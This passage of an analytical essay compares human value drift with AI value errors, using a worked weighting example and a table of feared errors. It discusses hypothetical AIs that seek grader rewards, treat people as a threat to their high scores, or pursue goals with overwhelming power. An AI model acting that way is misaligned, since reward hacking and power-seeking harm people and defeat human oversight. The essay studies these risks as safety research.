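In the next essay of his series, Carlsmith concedes that small differences between humans might also become enormous. Two people's values can agree in familiar situations, because both developed to fit them, but differ completely in extreme ones. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to end suffering, both give to charity today. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the endless repetition or simulated experience that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value.

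He thinks many people, even with total power, would do far better than an AI that turns everything into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. But he notes that societies have relied on checks and balances partly to avoid testing this.

Hanson's 2025 article makes a stronger form of the same objection in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his paraphrase, they argue that nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want later, just as nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would like artificial sweeteners. Hanson objects that this argument would apply equally to any descendants changed by selection or training. He also doubts that past training tells us nothing about later wants, and suggests that people might have a long time to respond to how AIs behave.

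Biology is the best reason to treat human value change and AI value errors differently. Garfinkel argues that biology gives humans very strong biases towards certain values, and perhaps hard limits, while AI systems need not have the same biases. He quotes an earlier article in which Hanson accepts that AI could in principle have any values, but expects early systems to take on roles close to human ones. They therefore disagree mainly about which values AI systems are likely to have.

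Current language models' survey answers mostly differ from people's by more than one generation's answers differ from another's. But the gap is often no larger than the gap between very different countries. This fits Hanson's expectation so far, although a model's answers are weak evidence of how it will act.

### Why the same distance can mean different losses

Suppose we care about three goods and give them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Our descendants give them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and an AI gives them 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The absolute differences from our weights add up to 0.4 in both cases. Suppose also that our descendants and the AI each get the same fixed budget to divide among the goods as they see fit, and that we judge the results by our own weights.

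How much we lose depends on how the benefit of a good grows with the amount spent on it. If it grows logarithmically, the best division of the budget simply follows the weights. We would spend 50%, 30% and 20%. With *w* for our weights and *v* for the other party's, their choice is as bad for us as losing this share of the budget:

1 − e^(−Σ w ln(w/v))

For the descendants, the sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.117, so the loss is about 11%. The AI allocates nothing to the third good. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no amount of the other two goods can make up for the lack of the third.

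If benefit grows as the square root instead, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. The loss becomes:

1 − (Σ wv)² / (Σ w² × Σ v²)

| Who spends the budget | Distance from our weights | Loss if benefit is logarithmic | Loss if benefit grows as the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants | 0.4 | 11% | 21% |
| AI | 0.4 | unbounded | 12% |

The order reverses because a good can now fall to zero without making the whole outcome worthless. The AI overspends on the good we care about most, which partly makes up for what it leaves out, while the descendants spend almost half their budget on the good we care about least.

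The comparison between human value drift and AI error depends on whether goods can replace one another. Music and sport probably can, at least in part. Conscious experience seems harder to replace, because without it nobody could enjoy anything else.

In the logarithmic case, putting a little weight on the missing good makes a large difference. If the AI's weights were 0.69, 0.3 and 0.01, our loss would be about 35%. If they were 0.699, 0.3 and 0.001, it would be about 59%, and a budget two and a half times as large would make up for it. Yet this second AI's weights are almost exactly as far from ours as those of an AI that gives the third good no weight.

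Growth can therefore hide the harm from a change in values. Mowshowitz expects that ancient people brought to the present would welcome longer lives and better houses, whatever they thought of modern attitudes. Their approval of the modern world as a whole wouldn't show that its values are close to theirs.

### Which feared errors lie outside the human range?

People fear several kinds of AI value error, and human history contains some of them:

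| Feared error | Nearest human case | Within the human record? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving shared values different weights | Differences between countries and cohorts | Yes |
| Leaving some people out of moral concern | Slavery, Nazi antisemitism | Yes |
| Lacking a value such as concern for experience | A few people's philosophies | Not as the values of a known society |
| Wanting high scores from whoever grades it | People who chase marks or status | Partly |
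| Wanting something useless to people, such as paperclips | None | No |
| Pursuing human-like values with overwhelming power | Dictators, on a far smaller scale | The values, but not the power |

An error in an AI's values can fall within the range of human values and still be catastrophic. Governments have tried to exterminate whole peoples, so an AI that did the same to one group would have human precedents, although no known society has set out to kill everyone.

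Some AI value errors could fall outside the human range and still do little damage. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* names reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended AI motive. If an AI only wanted a grader to give it a high score, its developers could easily arrange that. Such an AI would be strange by human standards but might do less damage than one with familiar human prejudices. An AI that wanted to secure high scores forever, and saw people as a threat to them, would be far more dangerous.

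A small error in an AI's values can become a large one if the AI is powerful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that even minor human-like flaws could matter greatly in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that developers don't need to build such systems. Cross and colleagues likewise favour designs that limit how hard an AI pursues its goals, such as "quantilizers", which choose from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best one.
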